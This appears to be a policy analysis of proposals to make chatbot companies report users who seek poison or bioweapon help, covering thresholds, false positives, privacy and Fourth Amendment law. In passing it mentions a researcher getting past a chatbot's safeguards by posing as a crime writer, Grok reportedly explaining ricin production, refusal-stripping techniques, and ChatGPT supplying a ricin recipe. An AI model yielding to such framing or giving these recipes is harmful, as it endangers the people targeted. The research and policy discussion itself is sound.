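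The heads of the chatbot companies wanted legal duties for a different industry, but calling the letter hypocritical is a little unfair. DNA suppliers signed it too, and a letter about DNA isn't a statement against reporting chatbot users. Still, its argument for records also applies to chatbots. The signatories wrote that "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse", and a user who knows that a company keeps flagged conversations may also be deterred. Certified DNA suppliers will have to keep records for at least eight years and banks keep theirs for five, while Anthropic's retention period for its Fable model is 30 days.

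DNA screening would also not address most of the queries in the Journal's article. It could stop someone who tried to order parts of an altered measles virus, but the user who asked about ricin would not have needed to order DNA, because ricin comes from a plant.

### Three proposals for chatbot companies

#### Marple's suspicious activity reports

In The Star, Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, compares his proposal to the reports banks make but does not set out the details of a law, so its effect would depend on how closely Congress followed the bank rule.

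A law closely modeled on the bank rule would easily cover the ricin user, because a request for a lethal recipe together with a remark about killing family gives anyone reason to suspect a crime. It might also cover the measles requests, because the bank rule doesn't require imminent danger. On both points, the law would require more reporting than OpenAI's referral threshold does.

The duty to report unexplained transactions would be harder to transfer to chatbots. A bank can ask what a payment was for, and most payments have a purpose that someone can check. People often ask chatbots questions out of curiosity, which is lawful but impossible to document. If companies had to report every question that lacked a good explanation, they would report many people who were only curious.

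Keeping a report secret from the user would also be difficult. OpenAI suspends users who ask for weapons, and a suspended user can guess that somebody has read the conversation. The police might prefer the company to leave the account open for a few days and monitor it, but the company would then be serving a person it believed to be dangerous.

The bank model also wouldn't fully remove the reluctance to share damaging transcripts that Marple suspects at OpenAI. The law protects banks from being sued over the disclosure, but it doesn't excuse other wrongdoing. A chatbot company with the same protection could still be sued over the recipe.

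Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, opposes such a duty because he fears it would make companies agents of the government, so that their searches of users' accounts could violate the Constitution. Banks face less of this problem because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional privacy right in a bank's records of their transactions. Courts have given more protection to the contents of private messages. The child protection law limits the problem by not requiring anyone to search. A chatbot law could do the same, but it would then depend on companies choosing to search.

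#### Van Dort's tipline

Van Dort, writing for the Minnesota law journal, models her proposal on the child protection system instead. Companies would send a tipline any content their algorithms flagged as a serious threat. The tipline could then consult an expert organisation, which would decide whether to tell the police. She argues that this would relieve companies of a decision they are badly placed to make, and that police would visit fewer harmless people.

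Her proposal places the expert judgement better than Marple's does. FinCEN mostly collects reports and lets investigators search them, which suits financial crimes that take months to investigate. But when a report describes a threat to poison two parents, someone needs to read it the day it arrives.

Whether the experts could keep up would depend on how many reports reached them. OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in three months, after its staff had reviewed the cases. If companies had to send every automated flag, the tipline could receive many times that number and develop a backlog like the one the Stanford researchers found among police. Requiring reports only after human review, as Lior proposes, would be more manageable, but companies would keep part of the decision that Van Dort wants to take away from them.

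She also limits the duty to credible threats of serious, imminent harm, and concedes that it may not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the danger was unclear. The same limit would exclude most slow pathogen projects. Her proposal would therefore improve on OpenAI's handling of biological queries mainly by changing who decides, since the test is almost the same.

#### Giansante's argument about thresholds

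Writing in a personal capacity for CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, Giansante argues that no institution should set its own reporting threshold when public safety is at risk, though she doesn't propose a particular system. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism, and health professionals have duties to report patients who pose a serious threat. A company that sets its own threshold and faces no consequences for getting it wrong will tend to do nothing.

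She is right about the incentives, but banks differ less from chatbot companies than she suggests. American banks are legally required to report certain transactions, but their managers choose the filters that determine which transactions get reviewed, so in practice banks set part of their own threshold too. However, they can't hide those choices from examiners, and they can be penalized for getting them badly wrong. For chatbot companies, regular inspection might achieve more than a precise legal definition of a threat, which would be very hard to write.

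Giansante also mentions talks between OpenAI and Canada's AI minister about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should know. This arrangement would resemble Van Dort's expert body, but it would be set up by agreement instead of by law.

### A specialist recipient for biological cases

None of the three proposals treats biology separately, although a biological query is hard for an ordinary police officer to assess. An officer can recognize the danger in a plan to attack a shopping mall, but few could tell whether a question about growing a virus came from a vaccine maker or whether the chatbot's answer would have worked.

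The DNA industry already has a better reporting arrangement. The FBI has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator in each field office, and the federal government has long advised DNA suppliers to contact these coordinators about suspicious orders. Congress could direct biological reports from chatbot companies to the same coordinators, who can consult scientists and have the power to investigate. A tipline like Van Dort's, or the Commerce Department under Moran's bill, would have to pass its cases on to someone else.

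The coordinators would be better suited to the measles requests than to the ricin case. A family poisoning is usually a matter for local police, who can get to the house sooner, and the science matters less once a user has talked about killing people. A sensible system would probably send the threat to local police immediately and ask the specialists about the poison.

### What a chatbot company can see

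Under the four existing systems, reporting begins after someone has moved money, shared an illegal image, or tried to buy a chemical or a piece of DNA. A chatbot company often has only what a user typed, and the user may never act on it. For the police, this is the biggest weakness of the comparison, because they can trace a purchase but can do little about a question except talk to the person who asked it.

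A chatbot conversation can be better evidence of intent than a bank report, because people sometimes explain themselves when they write. A bank rarely learns why a customer wants the money, and a DNA supplier sees a sequence and a delivery address. The ricin user reportedly told ChatGPT whom the poison might be for. A reporting duty focused on stated intent would make the most of such evidence, but it would miss people careful enough to ask only about the science.

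The difference between chatbot companies and chemical sellers may narrow as chatbots do more on their users' behalf. If a user asked ChatGPT agent to buy laboratory equipment after weeks of questions about a pathogen, OpenAI would see an attempted purchase as well as the conversation, which would put it in a position quite close to a chemical seller's.

For now, a person's questions to a chatbot and their orders for DNA usually reach different companies. A user could ask ChatGPT about a pathogen one month and order DNA the next, and each company might judge its own evidence too weak to report. An authority that received both reports could connect them. Banks face a similar problem, which federal law partly addresses by letting them share information about suspected money laundering and terrorism. FinCEN counts more than 7,200 institutions that have registered to do so. Chatbot companies and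 DNA suppliers have no equivalent.

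## Would a duty to report chatbot users work, and at what cost

How well a reporting duty would work depends largely on what triggers it. If companies had to report every automated flag, nearly all the reports would be about people who pose no danger. Requiring reports only for threats that an employee had read and found credible would produce far fewer reports, and a larger share of them would involve real threats, but a company could avoid the duty by having employees review fewer conversations.

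### False positives

People who plan to kill with a poison or pathogen are so rare that even an excellent detector would mostly flag harmless users. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, and 100 of them are plotters. A detector catches 95% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.001% of everyone else, or one person in 100,000. Employees then read every flagged conversation and keep 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

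| Stage | Plotters | Harmless users | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | About 10,000 | About 1% |
| Kept after human review | About 86 | About 100 | About 46% |

A police force that received the unreviewed flags would have to look into more than 100 people for each plotter it found. If employees reviewed the flags first, nearly half of the people reported would be plotters, but the employees would also wrongly clear nine or ten plotters, on top of the five the detector missed.

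The 46% also depends on generous assumptions. If there were only 10 plotters, or if the employees kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 8% of the remaining cases would be real. The second scenario is quite likely, because a conversation that a good detector wrongly flags will often alarm a person too.

The "hundreds" of users the Journal reported were people whose accounts OpenAI had decided to suspend, so the total number of flags was probably much larger. If the law had required a report for each suspended account, the authorities would have received a few hundred reports, which a small specialist team could read. A duty to report every flag could have produced many thousands of reports.

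OpenAI's referrals suggest that a few hundred reports are manageable. The company typically made 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. It made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026. If both figures count the same thing, the annual rate has risen more than 25-fold but is still far below the millions of reports that banks file.

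### Missing context and police capacity

Even a careful reviewer at a chatbot company usually has only a user's words to judge by, and those words often come from novelists, gamers and people venting. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay for a Canadian think tank, Diab argues that this lack of context separates chatbot companies from banks and doctors. Professionals who assess threats also look at a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons.

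Diab, a law professor, uses Tumbler Ridge as his example because professionals there already knew far more about Van Rootselaar than OpenAI did, including that she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. But the example also supports the opposite conclusion, since a report would have given the police the conversations, which they didn't have. Sean Zadig of Yahoo opposes a legal duty, but he told the New York Times (reprinted in The Star) that companies have an ethical obligation to act on such content, because "we're not in the position to determine what's happening behind the keyboard."

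This reply works only when the police already know something. In the ricin case they apparently didn't, so an officer would have started with the same few lines that OpenAI had. The officer could at least have visited the user or warned the parents, which a content reviewer can't easily do.

Diab also expects that a duty would lead companies to report doubtful cases to protect themselves, at a time when cybercrime already stretches the police. Mike Zajko, a sociologist who studies internet policy, said in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people type into ChatGPT. An expert body that sorted the reports first, like the tipline Van Dort proposes, would ease both problems. Diab concedes this but points out that the experts would have the same fragments as OpenAI's reviewers. To do better, they would need police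 or medical records, and many people would object to giving a new agency access to those.

He would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each company, with help from police and mental health experts. That could improve companies' decisions fairly quickly, but OpenAI could drop the standards later.

### Privacy and the case for transparency first

In Canada, Geist warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a reporting duty would be hard to confine to chatbots. Almost everything people write now passes through some company's servers, including emails and cloud documents, so the same standard would presumably apply to all of it. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference between that and monitoring chatbots.

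Unlike an email provider, which carries messages to other people, ChatGPT answers them. In the ricin case, OpenAI's product supplied the recipe, so the company had a reason to read the conversation that had nothing to do with the police. That did not make the user's words any less private. A duty to report that began after OpenAI's own review would have added no scanning, but it would have let the police, who have the power to arrest the user, read the conversation too.

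Geist wants the law to first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case, along with yearly totals of what they disclose to the authorities. If those standards proved too strict, the government could set uniform ones. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* also cautions against a reporting-first approach, which it says would raise constitutional concerns in Canada while neglecting how companies design their chatbots. In the ricin case, a better-designed chatbot would have refused to help, which would have protected the parents without anyone reading the user's chats.

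Companies publish very little about referrals. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. None of the six stated which facts decide a referral or promised to tell users afterwards. Only OpenAI wrote that people make the decision, and only OpenAI limited referrals to risks to life or physical safety. But its privacy policy reserves a broader right to share data with governments, for instance to protect property, and the company doesn't explain which document takes priority. Anthropic's policy covers serious harm to people or property. Google and xAI reserve the right to disclose data for safety reasons but don't name the police as a recipient.

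Publishing a standard would not have warned the ricin user's parents. But it would put little burden on companies, and yearly totals for biological cases would replace much of the guesswork about how many reports a duty would produce.

### Biologists and people in distress

A reporting duty could also stop people from asking harmless or useful questions. Cheon and colleagues cite two studies of what happened after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, and so did searches for terms that people thought might attract the government's attention. The studies show that people change what they look up when they think the authorities may be watching, but both concern spying by the state, so they are indirect evidence about the effect of companies reporting a few users.

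Biologists have particular reason to worry about being reported, because their ordinary questions can look like an attacker's. OpenAI's executives reportedly worried that too many refusals would hold up health researchers, and a visit from the FBI would be much worse than a refusal. People who study the risk of chatbot misuse could also be reported. In *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, Alexe (2026), a master's student in security studies, describes testing the safeguards of a chatbot called DeepAI by posing as a crime writer and asking how somebody might spread a virus.

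A law that made companies report dangerous topics would have required DeepAI to report her. She and nearly every working biologist would not be reported if the law required a sign that the user meant to hurt someone. Trusted-access schemes would help some of the rest, mostly people at established laboratories.

People in distress are harder to protect this way, because some of them do talk about violence. Some people already avoid calling 988, the American crisis line, because they fear being helped against their will, according to Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. Many find it easier to be honest with a chatbot. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* attributes this partly to chatbot companies generally not calling the police. If that is right, a well-known reporting duty could also make dangerous users harder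 to spot, since companies learn of threats only because people are candid.

The usual answer is to report only threats to others and to direct suicidal users to support services. Cheon and colleagues recommend this, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it did this. The other five companies' documents don't rule out reporting self-harm to the police. Suicidal users and those who threaten others also overlap, since Van Rootselaar and the Las Vegas bomber both took their own lives.

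Some companies are looking for a response between silence and a police report. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that ThroughLine, a startup that connects users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with crisis support, is exploring a similar service for people drawn to violent extremism. A trained counsellor might well have helped the ricin user, but the user could have ended the conversation at any time, and the parents would still have known nothing.

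### Harm from police visits

A false positive can harm the person reported as well as waste police time. Cheon and colleagues cite a warning that software that screens social media for suicide risk can lead to confrontations with the police or needless hospital stays. Police visits sometimes end in death. The Iowa Attorney General cites 2025 local news coverage of a Florida father who warned about AI after his son's deadly encounter with officers, though there is no indication that a chatbot company's report led to it.

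In a case from September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities. Police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She says she used Claude as a diary, according to the headline of a news article that Cheon and colleagues cite.

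Anthropic's decision is easy to defend, since she had named a target and a weapon. The criminal charge is more questionable. Some laws on threats assume that another person received the threat or could have seen it, and Cheon and colleagues think that whether words typed only to a chatbot qualify needs a separate legal judgement. They propose that a judge must approve any attempt to punish a user for the referred conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use the conversation in the ordinary way as evidence of other crimes, such as buying materials for a bomb.

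A safeguard like this would make mistakes less harmful. The police could check on a user whose chats seemed alarming, find a novelist or a diarist, and leave. It would not make the visit itself less dangerous, because that depends on who goes and what they have heard about the user.

### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from unreasonable searches and usually requires the police to get a warrant. It doesn't bind private companies, so OpenAI can scan conversations without a warrant. But courts do apply it to a private company that acts as the government's agent, and Zadig fears a reporting duty would make chatbot companies government agents.

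#### When a company becomes an agent of the state

A law can make a company a government agent without ordering it to search. In the leading case, federal rules authorised railways to test certain employees for drugs and alcohol but did not require the tests at issue. The rules also removed legal obstacles to testing and entitled the regulator to some of the results. The Supreme Court held that the government's "encouragement, endorsement, and participation" was enough to bring the tests under the Fourth Amendment, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) explains.

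In *United States v. Stevenson*, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a duty to report doesn't by itself make a provider the government's agent. Stevenson had argued that AOL acted for the government when it scanned his email, because federal law required the company to report any child abuse material it found. The Second Circuit rejected a similar claim about the messaging service Kik, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken by ECSPs*. In *United States v. Carsten Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the conviction of a defendant who made the argument about Facebook and Zadig's own company, Yahoo.

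The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the point, but Zadig's fear looks overstated if a law only requires companies to report what they have already found, and much more plausible if it makes them search. Heavy pressure to search might have the same effect as a requirement. *Internet.gov*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that the EARN IT Act would effectively have left companies no choice but to search. The bill would have exposed platforms to costly lawsuits over child abuse material unless they followed officially endorsed recommendations.

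On this reasoning, California's PAUSE Act is more open to legal challenge than the federal proposals, because it would require companies to look for threats. If a moderator then reported a user, a defence lawyer could argue that the state had ordered the search that produced the evidence.

#### What the police may read without a warrant

Once the police receive a report, they can probably read, without a warrant, the part of the ChatGPT conversation that an OpenAI reviewer has already read. The basis for this is a 1984 Supreme Court ruling about a package that FedEx employees had opened and found to contain white powder. The Court held that federal agents could look inside again without a warrant because they would learn nothing that the employees hadn't already learned.

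Courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open a file that only a company's software has examined. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), about a man who kept child abuse videos in his Google account, describes the split. When the file exactly matches one that a company employee has viewed before, the Fifth and Sixth Circuits let the police open it without a warrant, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require one. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), nobody at Google had opened the attachments that its software reported.

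Police have a weaker case for reading a flagged conversation without a warrant than for opening a matching file. The software is estimating what a new piece of writing means, and no employee has seen an identical one, so even the more permissive courts might require a warrant. Human review would largely avoid this problem, which is another reason to begin the duty after review rather than when the software flags a conversation.

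If a search violates the Fourth Amendment, the usual penalty is that a court may exclude the evidence at trial. In the Johnson case, a detective watched some of the videos without a warrant. The D.C. Circuit assumed that this was unconstitutional but still upheld the conviction, because he later took the matter to a magistrate judge and relied in good faith on the answer. Police can also act without a warrant in an emergency. In the ricin case, the Fourth Amendment would have been a bigger risk to a later prosecution than to the parents' safety.

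#### Whether users have a right to privacy in their chats

This matters only if users have a constitutional right to privacy in their chats. As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have decided whether they do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Under the traditional view, people give up this right when they hand information to a company, so it doesn't cover bank records.

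The Supreme Court weakened that view in June by ruling in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carried out a search when they obtained about two hours of a man's location data from Google. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling casts serious doubt on the traditional view for digital information. Anyone who models a chatbot law on the banks' duties can no longer assume that courts will treat chats like bank records.

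The law is still unsettled. In the Johnson case, Judge Randolph wrote separately that the defendant had no reasonable expectation of privacy because Google's terms of service had warned him about scanning. Randolph distinguished location data, which phones generate automatically, from files that a user chooses to upload. A prompt is more like an uploaded file, because the user typed it. But according to the law firm ZwillGen (2026), the Fourth Circuit held in 2026 that agreeing to a company's scanning doesn't give the government unrestricted access.

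The experts staffing a tipline might also need a warrant to read any part of a conversation that the company's staff hadn't read. The Tenth Circuit held in 2016 that the child protection clearing house, though a private nonprofit, was a government entity or agent when it opened a user's email, and Van Dort's proposal would have Congress create a similar body.

### Whether companies would look less

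If a company must report a threat only after an employee has read it, the company can reduce its reports by having employees review fewer conversations. Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* describes a lawsuit over a Florida man's suicide, which alleges that Google flagged his Gemini account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. If nobody at Google read those conversations, a duty triggered by human review would not have applied.

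The law on child abuse material creates the same temptation not to look, but companies search anyway. Google sent 547,875 reports to the clearing house in 2020, although no law required it to search. One of its managers told the court in the Johnson case that removing the material was critical to protecting the company's users, brand and business. OpenAI has a comparable reason to keep looking for bioweapon queries, since its safety case for releasing its models relies partly on monitoring. A reporting duty probably wouldn't make OpenAI switch off its monitoring software, but it might well make the company hire fewer reviewers.

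Congress could respond by requiring companies to review serious flags, but that would worsen the Fourth Amendment problem, because an order to read users' conversations is much closer to an order to search them.

The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* offers a possible compromise. Companies would have to write, publish and follow their own policy on when to escalate signs of violence, and a regulator could enforce it, but they would have no general duty to monitor. They would refer credible, specific and imminent threats after human review and use their discretion in less clear cases. A court might accept this more easily than an order to search, because the state would be enforcing the company's own promise. The ricin request might qualify for referral, depending on how strictly the company read "imminent", but a slow pathogen project would be left to the company's discretion.

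### Models that nobody monitors

A careful plotter can avoid every reporting duty by running an open-weight model at home. Pearl expects this to get easier, citing cheap models trained on the output of stronger ones and techniques that strip out a model's refusals. He thinks it is reasonable to worry that an uncensored version of today's frontier models could be available in perhaps two years. Some hosted services are also less strict than others. Inc. reported that a January 2026 investigation found Grok could be prompted to explain how to make ricin.

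The Las Vegas bomber's case suggests that many people won't be so careful. He asked about anonymous phones on a service whose operator could later connect the question to him. Van Rootselaar went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her. A reporting duty would mostly catch people like these, who are impulsive, distressed or bad at hiding. People who poison family members may often be among them. A trained biologist with a long-term plan, who could do the most damage with a virus, probably wouldn't be.

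### How well queries predict attacks

A duty to report queries assumes that they are some evidence of danger. People often cite the dispute over uplift in this argument, but that dispute is about how much harm a serious user could do with a chatbot's help. Settling it wouldn't show how likely a given user is to be serious.

Scientists disagree about how much chatbots help people make biological weapons, partly because they are talking about different skills. In one study, ChatGPT did better than most expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory protocols, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compares viruses to complex machines, and scientists who share his caution point out that making one takes equipment and repeated practice. A chatbot can be excellent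 at answering protocol questions but give little help with the physical work of making a virus.

Poisons require less skill, but the history of ricin is still mildly reassuring. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the poison was crude. This record is less reassuring when the targets are one or two people, such as two parents, because killing them doesn't require a weapon of mass destruction.

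The ricin arrest in Gujarat in November 2025 is the known case closest to those in the Journal's article. According to an assessment that Alexe summarises, the accused doctor and two younger accomplices had turned his apartment into a makeshift laboratory on instructions from an Islamic State handler. They allegedly planned to poison water supplies, temple food and crowded markets. The doctor had used search engines and at least one chatbot to research chemicals and possible suppliers, but had not managed to isolate any ricin.

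Inc. reports that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. Nothing in the coverage suggests that OpenAI alerted the police, so the chats seem to have helped build a case that was already open. Chats are commonly used this way. Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that when chats appear in criminal cases, it is often because suspects let officers look through their phones. The table compares four cases in which the authorities obtained a user's chats.

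| Case | What the user wrote | How the authorities learned of the chats | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Questions about an explosive, suppliers and anonymous phones | OpenAI checked after the attack and gave them the logs | Bomber dead, seven injured |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Scenarios involving gun violence | OpenAI contacted them after the attack | Eight victims and the attacker dead |
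| Gujarat, November 2025 | Questions about chemicals and suppliers | They recovered the chat history | Arrests, no ricin isolated |
| Florida, September 2026 | A statement that she would attack a sheriff's office | Anthropic reported it | Arrest on a threats charge |

Only the Florida case began with a company's referral, and nobody can say whether the woman involved would have attacked anyone. In the two attacks, the user had written something alarming days or months beforehand, so an earlier report could have given the police a chance to intervene.

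These cases can't show how often such questions lead to violence, because they are known only through an attack or an arrest. That would require knowing what share of people who asked similar questions went on to attempt violence. The hundreds of users in the Journal's article would be a good group to study, but there is no sign that anyone has followed up on them. Police records of what came of each report would begin to provide that figure within a year or two.

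Until then, the details of a conversation are a better guide than its topic. The Las Vegas bomber and the doctor in Gujarat both asked about suppliers, a step towards a purchase that investigators can trace. The ricin user reportedly talked about killing particular people. Cheon and colleagues would allow a referral without a date or a named target if the user had made concrete preparations and a reviewer had confirmed that the user intended to attack and had a realistic chance of carrying it out. A pathogen project could meet that test once the user tried to buy materials and revealed a wish to hurt people. The measles requests, as the coverage describes them, show neither.
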